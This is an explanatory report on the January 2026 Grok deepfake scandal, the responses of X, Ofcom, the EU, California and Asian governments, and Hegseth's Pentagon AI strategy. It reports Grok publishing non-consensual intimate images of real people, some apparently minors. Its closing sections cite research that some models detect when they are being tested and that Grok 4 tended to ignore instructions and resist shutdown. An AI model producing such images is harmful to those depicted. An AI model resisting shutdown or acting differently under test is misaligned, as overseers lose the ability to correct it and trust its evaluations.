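The first change to the product came almost a week later, when Grok's account began telling users who asked for an image that they needed a paid subscription. Sources date this to 8 or 9 January, and Gold reported for CNN that the change seemed to have come between Thursday and Friday. The restriction affected only requests that tagged Grok in a post. The edit button and Grok's own website and app were still open to everyone.

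Conger and colleagues found that the limit significantly reduced the number of images. X later argued that it would help to hold abusers accountable. St. Clair told Fortune (2026) that the limit was "not effective at all" and "a money grab". Many of the accounts targeting her already had verification, which X sells with its subscriptions. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, called it insulting to offer the same service to people who paid. When Hegseth announced on 12 January that Grok would join the Pentagon's portal, the limit was the only restriction X had put on the feature since the surge began.

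### Musk's defense

As governments opened investigations, Musk argued that Grok generates images only when a user asks, according to B2B News (2026). He denied that there were naked images of minors and attributed the explicit pictures to users' requests and a vulnerability in Grok. He said Grok was meant to allow only upper-body nudity of imaginary adults, as in an R-rated film, with variations for each country's laws (SC Media's *California probes xAI over Grok's explicit deepfakes*).

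Users did ask for the images, and some may have broken the law by doing so. But blaming them is a weaker defense of the product, because Grok's account published the results and xAI decided which requests Grok would accept. Common Sense Media reported that X and xAI also blamed "adversarial hacking", meaning requests written to defeat the safeguards. Some users may well have done this, but the requests Reuters described were in plain words. Musk's own standard also did not permit undressing real people.

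Musk's denial about minors is harder to judge. It is compatible with the CCDH's count of 101 pictures, because the CCDH's definition included swimwear and possibly none of the pictures showed a naked child. However, it contradicts reporting by Wired, cited by Harrison Dupré, that Grok's website was producing extremely graphic sexual images, some apparently of children.

### The restrictions of 14 January and what they missed

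X announced broader restrictions late on Wednesday 14 January. Some sources give the 15th, but ForkLog's *xAI Restricts Explicit Image Generation on X via Grok* (2026) shows the post from X's safety account with its date. X made three commitments:

- Grok's account would no longer edit images of real people into revealing clothing, for any user anywhere in the world
- only paying subscribers could create or edit images through that account
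- X would block all users from generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing in places where the law forbids it.

X described the first commitment as global, while the third applied only where such images were illegal. Some headlines suggested that this limit applied to the whole change.

The Associated Press tested the change the next morning. *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reported that free users could still edit images with the button on X and on Grok's website and app. A free account in California could still produce pictures of people in bikinis, though the article did not specify whether these were real people. Common Sense Media found it "relatively easy" to get revealing deepfakes from a free account. Wired, Bellingcat and The Verge reported that the app and website were still making realistic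 nude images of real people, including in the United Kingdom.

A week later the Times found that Grok's account ignored most requests to put women in bikinis but still dressed them in some other revealing outfits. The app and website still let users make sexual content in private. X had promised only to change Grok's account on X and to add blocks where the law required them, so not every gap broke that promise. But blocking a picture on X does little for the victim if users can still make it on the same company's website. Engadget reported that Apple and Google kept the Grok app in their stores, although their rules forbid such apps and 28 advocacy groups had asked them to act.

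X was also slow to remove what Grok had posted. On 15 January, 29 percent of the sexualized images of children in the CCDH's sample were still accessible on X. Deleting a post did not always delete the image, which could stay on X's servers at its own web address.

The best evidence on whether the restrictions lasted comes from Fontana and colleagues at Delft University of Technology. Between 19 February and 27 March they collected two million public conversations with Grok on X and examined about 50,000 in which it had generated an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as suspicious, and a person checked each one. In 1,526 cases, or 3.05 percent of the conversations examined, a user had explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok had complied. Excluding 57 cases in which users said the picture was of themselves, the share was 2.94 percent.

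The 65 percent and 3 percent figures measure different things, so the drop between them is not good evidence that X succeeded. The Delft team required an explicit request and a real person, while the CCDH counted anyone in swimwear. The Delft study shows that the global block did not stop every case, since these were public replies from the account that X had promised to restrict. The cases also kept appearing throughout the five weeks. Nine users accounted for a fifth of them, about 310 conversations, so X could have cut the abuse noticeably by suspending those accounts, a penalty its spokesperson had already promised in January.

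## What governments and regulators did in January 2026

Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok by the time Hegseth spoke on 12 January. Britain's online safety regulator opened a formal investigation into X that day. California followed two days later and the European Union on 26 January. Meanwhile, American officials threatened retaliation over British ministers' talk of blocking X.

### Steps taken before the speech

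Malaysia's communications regulator, the MCMC, sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January, demanding technical safeguards against images that could break Malaysian law. X replied on 7 and 9 January. According to the regulator's statement in The Vibes' *MCMC temporarily blocks access to Grok* (2026), the replies covered only user reporting tools and did not address the risks in Grok's design and operation. Users can report an image only after it has been made, so these tools could not have stopped Grok from publishing one.

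In Britain, Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the Online Safety Act, contacted X on Monday 5 January. It gave X until Friday 9 January to explain how X was protecting UK users, and X answered in time. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) also asked X and xAI how they were complying with data protection rules, according to its *Statement in response to Grok AI on X* (2026), dated 7 January.

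The European Commission, the EU's executive body, condemned the images as unlawful on 5 January. Three days later it ordered X to keep all internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026. GDN Online's *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents* reported that this extended an order from the previous year about X's algorithms and the spread of illegal content. Such an order prevents a company from deleting possible evidence but does not open a case, and The Brussels Times' *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok* noted that the Commission had not yet opened one.

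Accounts of an "EU investigation" into Grok's images at the time of Hegseth's speech therefore refer to these earlier steps. The Commission already had a case open against X, but it had opened that case in December 2023, two years before the surge in images.

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia did so the next day. They were the first countries to block it, according to *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026). An Indonesian official, Alexander Sabar, said initial findings showed that Grok had no effective safeguards against pornographic content based on real photos of Indonesian residents. The country's communications minister, Meutya Hafid, called such deepfakes "a serious violation of human rights". Malaysia's regulator said its block would last until X and xAI had effective safeguards in place. *Indonesia maintains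 block on AI chatbot Grok pending compliance* (The Star, 2026) reported that Indonesia's block was still in force on 26 January, while the communications ministry waited for assurance that Grok met its requirements.

Both governments announced blocks on Grok, not on X. *U.K. investigation into X over allegedly illegal deepfakes* (Nolan, 2026) said that the two countries had blocked X, and a Liberal Democrat spokesperson made the same mistake in the House of Commons. The difference matters for the British debate, which was about blocking the whole of X.

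### What Ofcom had to establish

Ofcom announced its formal investigation on the morning of 12 January. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's X Probed by UK Over Grok's Thousands of Sexualized Images* (2026) appeared at 1:21 pm UTC (7:21 am in South Texas), so the news was almost certainly public before Hegseth began his speech.

Ofcom does not tell platforms which posts to delete. It judges whether their safeguards do enough to keep material that breaks UK law away from British users. In its announcement, Ofcom (2026) listed six duties that X might have breached:

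- assessing the risk that people in the UK would see illegal content, and updating that assessment before any significant change to the service
- taking appropriate steps to keep people from seeing "priority" illegal content, which includes intimate images shared without consent and child sexual abuse material
- removing illegal content quickly after learning of it
- having regard to protecting users from breaches of privacy law
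- assessing the risks to children, and again updating the assessment before significant changes
- using highly effective age checks to keep children from seeing pornography.

The duty to update the risk assessment is probably the easiest to check. The button for editing other people's pictures was on X's website by 24 December, so Ofcom could ask for the assessment X had made before then. On 27 January, Ofcom officials told an audience in Edinburgh that the case centered on whether X had properly assessed the risks of Grok's image editing (Figueiredo, 2026, *Grok ban remains on table, but UK regulator warns of 'high bar'*).

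The investigation covered sharing images on X but not making them. *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, explained that the offense of creating an intimate image without consent was not yet in force. Parliament had passed the offense in 2025, and on 12 January the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told the Commons that it would take effect that week and that she would make it a priority offense under the Online Safety Act. She also promised a new offense of supplying "nudification" tools (Kendall, *Secretary of State statement to the House of Commons*, 2026).

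Kendall told MPs that the Act covered some chatbots, those that search the live web or let users share content with one another, but that her officials had found further gaps. The Act clearly covered Grok's account on X because it posted images where other users could see them. It was less clear whether the Act covered Grok's separate website and app, where users could make images in private. Ofcom had received a reply from xAI on 9 January and was still assessing whether to investigate the company too.

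If Ofcom finds a breach, it must issue a provisional decision and let X respond before it makes a final one. It can then fine X up to £18 million or 10 percent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and order it to fix the problem. Kendall told MPs that the investigation "must not take months and months".

### Who raised the possibility of banning X

Ministers began to hint at stronger action on 7 January, when David Hanson, a Home Office minister, told lawmakers that the government would step in if Ofcom failed to act (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt pledges to act on X's Grok intimate deepfakes*). The next day Keir Starmer, then prime minister, called the images "disgraceful" and "disgusting" in a radio interview and said, "I've asked for all options to be on the table." CBS News' *U.K. says ban on Elon Musk's X platform "on the table"* (2026) took this to include a ban,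 although Starmer did not use the word in the remarks it quoted.

Kendall was more explicit on 9 January, after X had limited image requests to paying users. In DSIT's *Technology Secretary statement on xAI's Grok image generation and editing tool* (2026), she reminded xAI that the Act includes "the power to block services from being accessed in the UK". She said Ofcom would have the government's full support if it decided to use that power, and repeated the point in the Sunday Telegraph that weekend.

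On 12 January Kendall confirmed to an MP that "absolutely no options are off the table" if X did not change its approach, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Social Media* (2026). She called the blocking power a "backstop" against a company that repeatedly refused to comply. Brussels Signal's *UK investigates X and contemplates ban US pushes back* (2026) reported that the business secretary, Peter Kyle, said a ban was "of course" possible but that the decision lay with Ofcom. That evening Starmer told Labour MPs, "If X cannot control Grok, we will".

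The opposition parties disagreed about restricting access to X. The Liberal Democrats wanted Ofcom to do so at once and the National Crime Agency to open a criminal investigation. The Conservative technology spokesperson supported enforcement against illegal images but objected to banning a site with 21 million monthly users in the UK. She said no government had ever proposed blocking TikTok, Google or Facebook wholesale for the frequent misuse of their sites. Nigel Farage, the leader of Reform UK, called the images "horrible in every way" but said that a ban would infringe free speech, according to Sky News' *UK 'won't back down' in row with Elon Musk's X* (2026).

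Some MPs also wanted the government to close its own accounts on X. Kendall said she would keep this under review, but that 19 million people in Britain used the site and more than a quarter of them relied on it as their main source of news.

Starmer was less combative by 14 January. He told the Commons he had learned that morning that X was acting, and said the government would fully back Ofcom if X did not act, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2026). X announced its broader restrictions later that day. Ofcom welcomed them on 15 January and kept its investigation open.

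### How a court could block X

Starmer and Kendall could not have banned X themselves under the Online Safety Act. Ofcom would have had to ask a court for what it calls "business disruption measures". The Act provides for two kinds of order, and the process would run as follows:

1. Ofcom gathers evidence that X is breaching its duties and that the breach is continuing.
2. Ofcom may apply for a service restriction order under section 144 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*. The order applies to companies that provide services to X, such as payment providers or advertisers, and can require them to withdraw.
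3. Ofcom may apply for an access restriction order under section 146, which requires internet providers to block the site in the UK. It must consider that a service restriction order has failed to prevent significant harm to people there, or would be unlikely to prevent it.
4. The court decides. It may make an order only if this is appropriate and proportionate to prevent significant harm to people in the UK.

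The Act therefore treats a block as a last resort. Ofcom can skip the milder order, but it then has to explain why that order would probably not be enough. A block would only affect access from the UK. One MP asked how the government would stop people from getting around it with a virtual private network, which hides a user's location. Kendall said she believed a ban could be enforced but did not say how.

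Both kinds of order also have an interim version for urgent cases. The power to make interim blocking orders has been in force since 10 January 2024, but it is hard to use in practice. Oliver Griffiths, Ofcom's group director for online safety, explained why in a letter to a House of Lords committee on 6 October 2026 (Griffiths, 2026, *Online Safety Act*). Ofcom must show that a company is probably breaking the rules and that the harm is too serious to wait for the investigation to finish. Proving a probable breach takes about as much evidence as a full order would. Griffiths suggested letting Ofcom apply once it had grounds to suspect a breach, if the matter was urgent and there was a risk of serious harm to the public interest.

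The requirement that a breach be ongoing is a bigger obstacle in X's case. Griffiths wrote that Ofcom cannot start the court process against a service that has stopped breaking the rules, even if the service could easily break them again. Ofcom had the same problem three months earlier with an online suicide forum. Because the forum had blocked most UK users, Ofcom had no basis for asking a court to make internet providers block it, according to Figueiredo (2026), in *UK watchdog's online suicide forum enforcement hits jurisdictional limits*.

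X could therefore have removed the threat of a block by fixing Grok, whatever it had done before, so Ofcom's power to seek one was more useful for putting pressure on X than for punishing it. X's restrictions of 14 January made a court order less likely, although reporters soon found ways around them. On 27 January Ofcom said it could still ask for a block but would have to clear a "high bar" to avoid a legal challenge.

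Griffiths also noted that Ofcom has trouble collecting fines and cannot ask a court to block a service merely because its owner has not paid one. By October 2026 it had imposed 31 fines totaling more than £7 million on 11 providers, and only two providers had paid, for a total of £135,000. But most of the services it had pursued were small and based abroad, and Griffiths expected large companies to be more likely to pay and to have UK assets that Ofcom could pursue.

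Griffiths also wrote that the process would remain slow even with his other changes, because a court has to approve each order. He proposed that Parliament consider letting Ofcom issue interim orders to companies when there was an urgent and serious risk of harm. Sir Jeremy Wright, a Conservative MP, had asked Kendall about a similar power on 12 January.

### The American threats and the free-speech argument

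Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican member of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, was among the first American politicians to threaten Britain. On 9 January she posted that if Starmer banned X, she would introduce a bill to sanction "not only Starmer, but Britain as a whole". She compared the case to Brazil, where restrictions on X had led to US tariffs, visa revocations and sanctions (The London Economic, 2026). On 12 January the House Judiciary Committee told Brussels Signal that the calls for a ban arose because X "permits free speech".

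Sarah Rogers, the State Department's undersecretary for public diplomacy, also objected. She first accused Britain of considering a "Russia-style X ban" to protect people from "bikini images" (The Independent, *US warns UK against 'Russia-style' ban on Musk's X*). On 13 January, the day after Hegseth's speech, she told the British channel GB News that "nothing is off the table" if Britain went ahead with a ban. The Washington Examiner's *US issues stark warning to UK over potential ban of Musk's X* cited a Telegraph report that the department was considering barring British officials from travelling to the US. Eastern Eye's *US warns of travel sanctions for UK officials over potential X ban* also mentioned reported plans to subpoena Ofcom staff who entered the United States.

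Britain had reason to take the objections from Rogers and Luna seriously. In December, Nolan recounted, the Trump administration had barred five Europeans from the United States for allegedly pressing technology companies to censor American viewpoints. But Rogers and Luna were objecting to a ban, and neither threatened to retaliate over Ofcom's investigation alone.

Rogers argued that Britain was singling out X for its politics, since other AI tools could make similar pictures. In her view, the British government wanted to "curate a public square" and suppress opinions it disliked. Musk made the same comparison, called the government "fascist" and accused it of wanting "any excuse for censorship".

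Kendall replied that the images were illegal and that the law against them had nothing to do with opinion. In Britain it is a crime to share intimate images, including pictures of people in their underwear, without consent. She also cited a report by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against child abuse images, of "criminal imagery" of children as young as 11. "Bikini images" therefore poorly described what the regulator was investigating. Ofcom added that the Act does not require platforms to restrict what people in other countries can see.

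By January Ofcom had investigated more than 90 platforms and fined an AI nudification site for lacking robust age checks, so the claim that its investigation singled out X is weak. Grok also differed from most rival tools because it published its pictures directly on a social network. The objection is stronger against blocking X, which would also have cut millions of people off from lawful posts. This is why the Act requires a court to consider whether a block is proportionate.

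American politicians were also less united than the threats suggested. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, wrote on 7 January that many of the images clearly violated the Take It Down Act, a US law on intimate images shared without consent that he had sponsored and President Trump had signed. He wanted X to remove them and add safeguards. David Lammy, Britain's deputy prime minister, said that Vice President JD Vance had agreed with him in a private meeting in Washington that manipulating such images was "entirely unacceptable". Vance had often criticized European online safety laws.

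### California's investigation of xAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of xAI on 14 January, hours before X announced its broader restrictions. In a statement quoted in The Markup's *California investigates Elon Musk's AI company after avalanche of complaints* (2026), he wrote that people had used the material to harass others across the internet. xAI did not answer The Markup's questions about the investigation.

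Two days later Bonta sent xAI a formal demand to stop. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026), the demand covered making sexually explicit deepfakes without consent, helping others to make them, and sexual images of anyone who appears to be under 18. Bonta cited the state's civil and criminal laws on such images and its law against unfair business practices. He gave xAI five days to confirm what it was doing in response. He noted that the company had used Grok's "spicy mode" as a selling point, which makes it harder for xAI to blame its users alone.

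Some reports, including The Record's *EU launches formal investigation into X and Grok over sexual images*, date the start of the investigation to 16 January, the day of the letter.

California also had a newer law against deepfake pornography, AB 621. Sam Dordulian, a lawyer who once worked in the sex crimes unit of the Los Angeles District Attorney's Office, told CalMatters (2026) that X and xAI appeared to be violating it.

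Bonta's investigation bears more directly on the Pentagon's supplier than the British and EU cases do, because he was investigating xAI, which had signed the agreement to put Grok on GenAI.mil. Ofcom and the Commission opened their cases against X as a platform. Bonta is also a US official, so the objections did not come only from foreign governments.

According to Simmons & Simmons, by 15 January India had sent X a formal notice demanding that it stop the spread of sexually explicit AI content, and French prosecutors had opened a criminal investigation.

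### The Commission's case under the Digital Services Act

The European Commission opened formal proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act (DSA) on 26 January, two weeks after Hegseth's speech. The DSA places extra duties on very large online platforms, which must identify and assess the "systemic risks" of their services in the EU (Article 34) and reduce them (Article 35).

According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission had to establish whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into the platform, including the spread of illegal content, effects related to gender-based violence, and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. It also had to establish whether X had sent the Commission a special risk report before launching Grok's functions.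 The DSA requires such a report when a new function has a critical effect on a platform's risks.

Like Ofcom, the Commission was examining what X had done to prevent harm, so it did not have to prove that each picture was illegal. Much of the evidence would be in X's internal records, so the 8 January order to keep them was important. The Commission wrote that the risks "seem to have materialised", but stressed that opening proceedings did not decide the outcome.

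On the same day, it extended the case it had opened in December 2023 to examine the systems that choose which posts X shows to each user. According to PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*, the extended case included X's switch to recommendations based on Grok.

Article 74 of the DSA limits fines for such breaches to 6 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, compared with Ofcom's limit of 10 percent of qualifying revenue. The Commission had fined X €120 million under the same law in December 2025, partly over advertising transparency and researchers' access to data. X called that fine "an unprecedented act of political censorship".

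The Paypers' *European Commission probes X over Grok under Digital Services Act* reported that, before a final decision, the Commission could also request information, carry out inspections and impose interim measures if X did not do enough to fix the problem. Bellissens (2026) explained in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* that the Commission could also settle the case by accepting commitments offered by X.

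## Hegseth's announcement of 12 January 2026 and the strategy behind it

Hegseth spent two sentences of a long speech on Grok. Most of the rest was about how the Pentagon should develop and buy technology, and it followed a strategy memorandum he had signed three days earlier, on 9 January. The memorandum (Department of War, 2026) sets out how the Pentagon would choose AI models from then on.

### The speech at Starbase

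Musk hosted the event at Starbase, the town SpaceX built around its rocket factory in South Texas. He also owned the company whose product Hegseth had come to announce. Hegseth had just toured the factory with senior Pentagon officials, and members of Congress also attended the event. According to the official transcript, the Department of War's *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*, Musk opened by telling the audience that SpaceX wanted to "make Star Trek real" and then introduced Hegseth.

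Hegseth presented SpaceX as a model for the Pentagon. He said the department needed Musk's approach: "question every requirement, delete the dumb ones and accelerate like hell". He named SpaceX among the companies that would help the Pentagon expand its computing power, and recalled that SpaceX and the software company Palantir once had to sue the department for a chance to compete for contracts. But SpaceX did not yet own xAI, and its work on rockets did not show how carefully xAI tested its chatbot.

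### What Hegseth promised

Hegseth said Grok would join GenAI.mil and "go live later this month". He thanked Musk's team, then added that "very soon" the Pentagon would have the world's leading AI models on "every unclassified and classified network".

Hegseth made separate promises about Grok and about classified networks, but so close together that they are easy to hear as a single promise to put Grok on every military network. His promise about Grok followed from the agreement of 22 December 2025, which covered sensitive but unclassified data, and he named a company, a website and a month. He gave no company or date for the classified networks, so the Pentagon could have kept that promise without Grok.

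The press release issued that day, the Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, linked the two promises more closely. It named Gemini and Grok as examples of the models that staff would use on GenAI.mil at "Impact Level (IL-5) and above classification levels". The Pentagon was evidently considering Grok for classified work, as xAI had already announced in December, but the release gave no date for that either. In the memorandum, Hegseth made GenAI.mil one of seven "pace-setting projects" and called for models "at all classification levels", without naming a supplier.

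Hegseth did not mention the sexualized images, the home addresses or any safety review of Grok. Toropin and Klepper reported that the Pentagon did not immediately answer questions about Grok's problems. The Pentagon may still have tested Grok privately or planned to do so before the launch. But Hegseth gave the launch date without conditions, on the day Ofcom opened its investigation and after two countries had blocked the product.

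### The new rules for choosing models

In the speech, Hegseth redefined "responsible AI" at the Pentagon as "objectively truthful AI capabilities" that staff use securely and within the law. He promised to judge models "on this standard alone", which he described as factual accuracy, relevance to the mission and the absence of "ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications". Taken literally, "alone" rules out considering what a supplier's product has done to members of the public.

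The memorandum contains the detailed orders:

- **Objectivity:** the CDAO had 90 days, until 9 April, to establish benchmarks for "model objectivity" as a primary criterion for buying AI.
- **Usage limits:** the Pentagon had to use models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Its acquisition chief had 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" wording into contracts for AI services.
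- **New versions:** the CDAO had to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to reach staff within 30 days of public release. This too would be a primary criterion for future purchases.
- **Waivers:** a monthly Barrier Removal Board could waive any requirement not set by statute.

Hegseth did not explain how the Pentagon would measure objectivity. He objected to "ideological 'tuning'" that makes a model's answers less truthful, and his only examples were diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and "social ideology". A benchmark can check a model's answers against settled facts, but someone has to decide which questions have a settled answer. The Pentagon was still working on this in the autumn. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reported on 23 October that the Pentagon's contracting policy office had sent acquisition leaders a memo on President Trump's "truth-seeking"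 and "ideological neutrality" directives.

Under the "any lawful use" clause, a supplier gives up the power to forbid lawful uses of its model, and the law becomes the only limit. AI companies usually publish a usage policy that lists what customers may not do, which could forbid, for example, surveillance that the law permits. The argument for the clause is that elected officials should decide how the military operates, and that commanders need to know a tool will be available. However, a supplier may also forbid a use because its model is not reliable enough for it, and the memorandum makes no exception for such limits.

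In *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, the law firm Holland & Knight expected the clause to conflict with common commercial safety guardrails and suggested that companies might need separate military and civilian products. A law-firm note on LexBlog pointed out that the Pentagon had not yet published the wording. It was also unclear how the rule would apply to refusals that a company trains into the model, which are not part of a usage policy. Hegseth's remark that the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars" suggests that he objected to such refusals as well.

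The 30-day target leaves little time to find out how a new model behaves. X took three weeks after its "Edit image" button appeared to impose broader restrictions on Grok, even though millions of people were using it in public. Quick updates can also improve safety, because a new version may correct an old one's faults. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports that some later OpenAI and Anthropic models were both more capable and better behaved than their predecessors. But Grok 4.20 did worse than Grok 4.1 in xAI's own test with malicious tasks.

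A supplier can also change a chatbot without releasing a new model. xAI blamed Grok's Hitler posts of July 2025 on an update that brought back old instructions. Checks tied to new model releases would not catch such a change.

In his speech, Hegseth called the board with the power to waive requirements a "barrier removal SWAT team". It would work under Emil Michael, the chief technology officer, and refer unresolved problems to the deputy secretary. The barriers Hegseth listed included testing and the "authority to operate", the formal approval a system needs before it can run on a military network. The board could waive the Pentagon's own rules on these subjects but could not set aside an act of Congress, such as the defense authorization act for 2026. According to CNAS, that act requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models and to set up a senior committee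 on advanced AI. Holland & Knight expected the Pentagon to keep strict cybersecurity requirements for its suppliers.

### "Imperfect alignment"

Hegseth wrote in the memorandum that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and he repeated this almost word for word at Starbase. He did not define alignment, as CNAS notes. In AI research, the word usually means that a system pursues the goals its designers or operators intend. The CDAO's own glossary defines it more broadly, as a measure of whether a model's behavior and outputs represent human preferences or values.

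The best argument for the sentence starts from what rivals are doing. The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* summarizes a debate in which one team argued that falling behind technologically is the most dangerous risk, that moving first is the best deterrent, and that the country cannot wait for proper legislation. CNAS calls the Pentagon's urgency "appropriate" and notes that China's military has been looking to build language models into its command and intelligence systems.

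No existing model is perfectly aligned, so a military that waited for one would deploy nothing and couldn't learn from use. Many of Grok's errors would also do little harm. An officer who reads a bad contract summary, for example, can correct it. Hegseth wanted to get new tools to users early, collect their feedback "within days not years" and treat failure as a way to learn.

The main objection is that this approach works for errors people notice, and misalignment can go unnoticed. CNAS distinguishes a misaligned system from one that is merely unreliable in three ways:

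- It may pass every test because the wrong goal happens to produce the right behavior in testing. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent on game levels where a coin always lay at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went right.
- It may get worse as it becomes more capable. A targeting system that has learned to look for the wrong things will become better at finding them.
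- Its errors may add up, because it keeps working toward the wrong goal and may resist correction.

All of this is more likely to matter in war, where models face situations nobody tested for and an enemy trying to cause failures. Some models can also detect when they are being tested. In some of Anthropic's alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of suspecting a test more than 80 percent of the time, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor. CNAS adds that Grok 4, the version on sale when xAI won its Pentagon contract, had a "pronounced tendency to ignore instructions and resist shutdown".

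CNAS concludes that lack of trust will increasingly be the limit on military AI. Commanders will not give a system access to sensitive data or weapons if they cannot rely on it, so neglecting alignment could eventually slow adoption. This objection is stronger than a general call for caution because it applies even if one accepts Hegseth's goal of speed.

The argument for speed holds up well for office work, where a person reviews the output. It is much weaker for the project Hegseth called Agent Network, although he applied the same sentence to both. Agent Network would use AI agents for decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution"; the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.

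Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objected that the Pentagon would measure success by the rate of adoption, regardless of reliability or performance. This is partly right. Hegseth ordered monthly reports on deployment speed and wanted usage figures to guide future spending, but he also asked for measures of "mission impact", on which a useless tool should score badly. He did not ask for any measure of how often a model misbehaves.

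GenAI.mil still had only Gemini when Hegseth spoke. CNAS recommends that agencies buy from two or more independent developers, so that a fault in one company's model does not affect everything and the models can help check each other. This supports adding Grok, or at least another model, to the portal.

### The order to open military data

Hegseth complained at Starbase that too much military data was "stranded" in separate databases, and ordered the CDAO to make "all appropriate data" available for "AI exploitation". Every service and component had 30 days to hand over a catalogue of its data. Anyone who refused a request for data had to justify the refusal to Michael within seven days. Officials who kept obstructing access could lose their posts or their funding. The same rules would apply to intelligence data.

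In the memorandum, Hegseth described the CDAO's new power more broadly, writing that it could order the release of "any" department data to "cleared users with valid purpose, consistent with security guidelines". Much of this enforced existing policy. The requirement to keep data catalogues comes from a Pentagon memorandum of May 2021, under the Biden administration. Hegseth added a short deadline and penalties.

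The order does not settle how much of the data AI suppliers could see. Hegseth said the data was invisible to "operators, engineers and industry who could help us exploit it", so he wanted companies to have some access. *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Lopez's Pentagon news story on the speech, gives the phrase as "industry [partners]", which is no clearer. The memorandum does not mention companies in this passage. But contractors' employees can hold security clearances, and xAI had said in July 2025 that it would offer the government cleared engineers. Such an engineer might count as a cleared user if the Pentagon accepted the purpose as valid.

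Toropin and Klepper described the policy as a push to feed as much military data as possible into AI. That could mean letting a model read a document to answer an officer's question, using Pentagon records to adapt a model on the Pentagon's own computers, or letting a supplier take the data away to train its commercial products. Hegseth's order clearly encourages the use of data inside the Pentagon's systems. It does not authorize suppliers to keep the data or train their products on it, but it does not explicitly forbid this either, beyond its reference to security guidelines. Whether xAI may do so would depend on the unpublished data terms of its Pentagon agreement.

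### The Biden administration's framework

The Biden administration had tried to control military AI mainly by restricting what agencies could do with it. The Executive Office of the President's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) applied to AI in national security systems. Among other things, it prohibited agencies from using AI to:

- track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights
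- infer a person's religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation from biometric data alone
- estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained human oversight
- circulate intelligence analysis based only on AI output without warning readers
- replace the human role in actions critical to a president's decision on using nuclear weapons.

An "any lawful use" clause would still exclude some of the uses the framework prohibited, because the framework partly restated existing law, but probably not all of them. For example, an intelligence report written entirely by AI, with no warning to readers, may be unwise but not illegal. The framework's ban on such reports would have been relevant to Grok, since the Pentagon was advertising Grok's access to live posts from X.

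For other "high-impact" uses, such as labelling someone a suspected terrorist, agencies had to assess the risks and test the system in realistic conditions before using it. They were not to use it unless the benefits meaningfully outweighed the remaining risks. Officials could already waive these safeguards, but the conditions for waivers were much looser under Hegseth.

| | Framework of October 2024 | Memorandum of January 2026 |
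|---|---|---|
| Who may waive | The agency's chief AI officer, in consultation with civil liberties or other officials | The Barrier Removal Board |
| What they may waive | Minimum safeguards for a specific AI system | Any requirement not set by statute |
| Grounds | A written finding that the safeguard would increase certain risks, block critical operations or gravely damage national security | None specified |
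| Time limit | One year, renewable | None specified |
| Reporting | To the department head and the president's national security adviser within three days, with a public count each year | None specified |

Toropin and Klepper found it unclear whether the Biden prohibitions still applied when Hegseth spoke. They probably still applied on paper. In June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded the Biden memorandum behind the framework and "associated guidance". He would have had little reason to do this if the framework had already lapsed. The June memorandum does not show whether the Pentagon was following the framework in January.

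EPIC objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that Trump's memorandum gave agencies little guidance on how to protect people's rights. The memorandum did restore some emphasis on control by requiring agencies to test their AI and ensure that it is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable." The White House defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior toward given objectives, which is close to what researchers mean by alignment. The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially alter a system the military depends on without the government's approval.

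The Biden framework would probably not have kept Grok off GenAI.mil. Drafting and summarizing are not high-impact uses, and the prohibitions covered agencies' own uses of AI, not scandals over a product's use by the public. The most relevant provision required senior leaders to approve high-impact uses that could harm the country's reputation or foreign policy interests. Even if that had applied to Grok, Hegseth, as the Pentagon's most senior leader, could have given the approval himself.

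### Grok's record under the new criteria

Hegseth announced a January launch for Grok, although the objectivity benchmarks, the Pentagon's main test for AI models, were not due until April. The other new criteria were for future purchases, and the agreement with xAI was already three weeks old. Grok's record up to then can still be compared with the criteria.

Grok's Holocaust denial and its claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in May 2025 would fail any test of factual accuracy. A benchmark that checks facts may not catch its praise for Hitler in July, because that was an opinion. xAI's instruction to Grok to match the tone of the posts it was answering would also be a problem, since a chatbot that repeats its users' views is not objective. But Hegseth's only examples of ideological tuning came from the political left, so a benchmark built around them might miss xAI's other instruction,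 about "politically incorrect" claims.

The exposure of shared conversations is relevant to Hegseth's requirement that staff use AI securely, although it happened on the consumer service. Grok 4's tendency to ignore instructions and resist shutdown falls under "imperfect alignment", a risk that Hegseth had told the department to accept. This tendency would have mattered more after June, when the White House required systems to be controllable.

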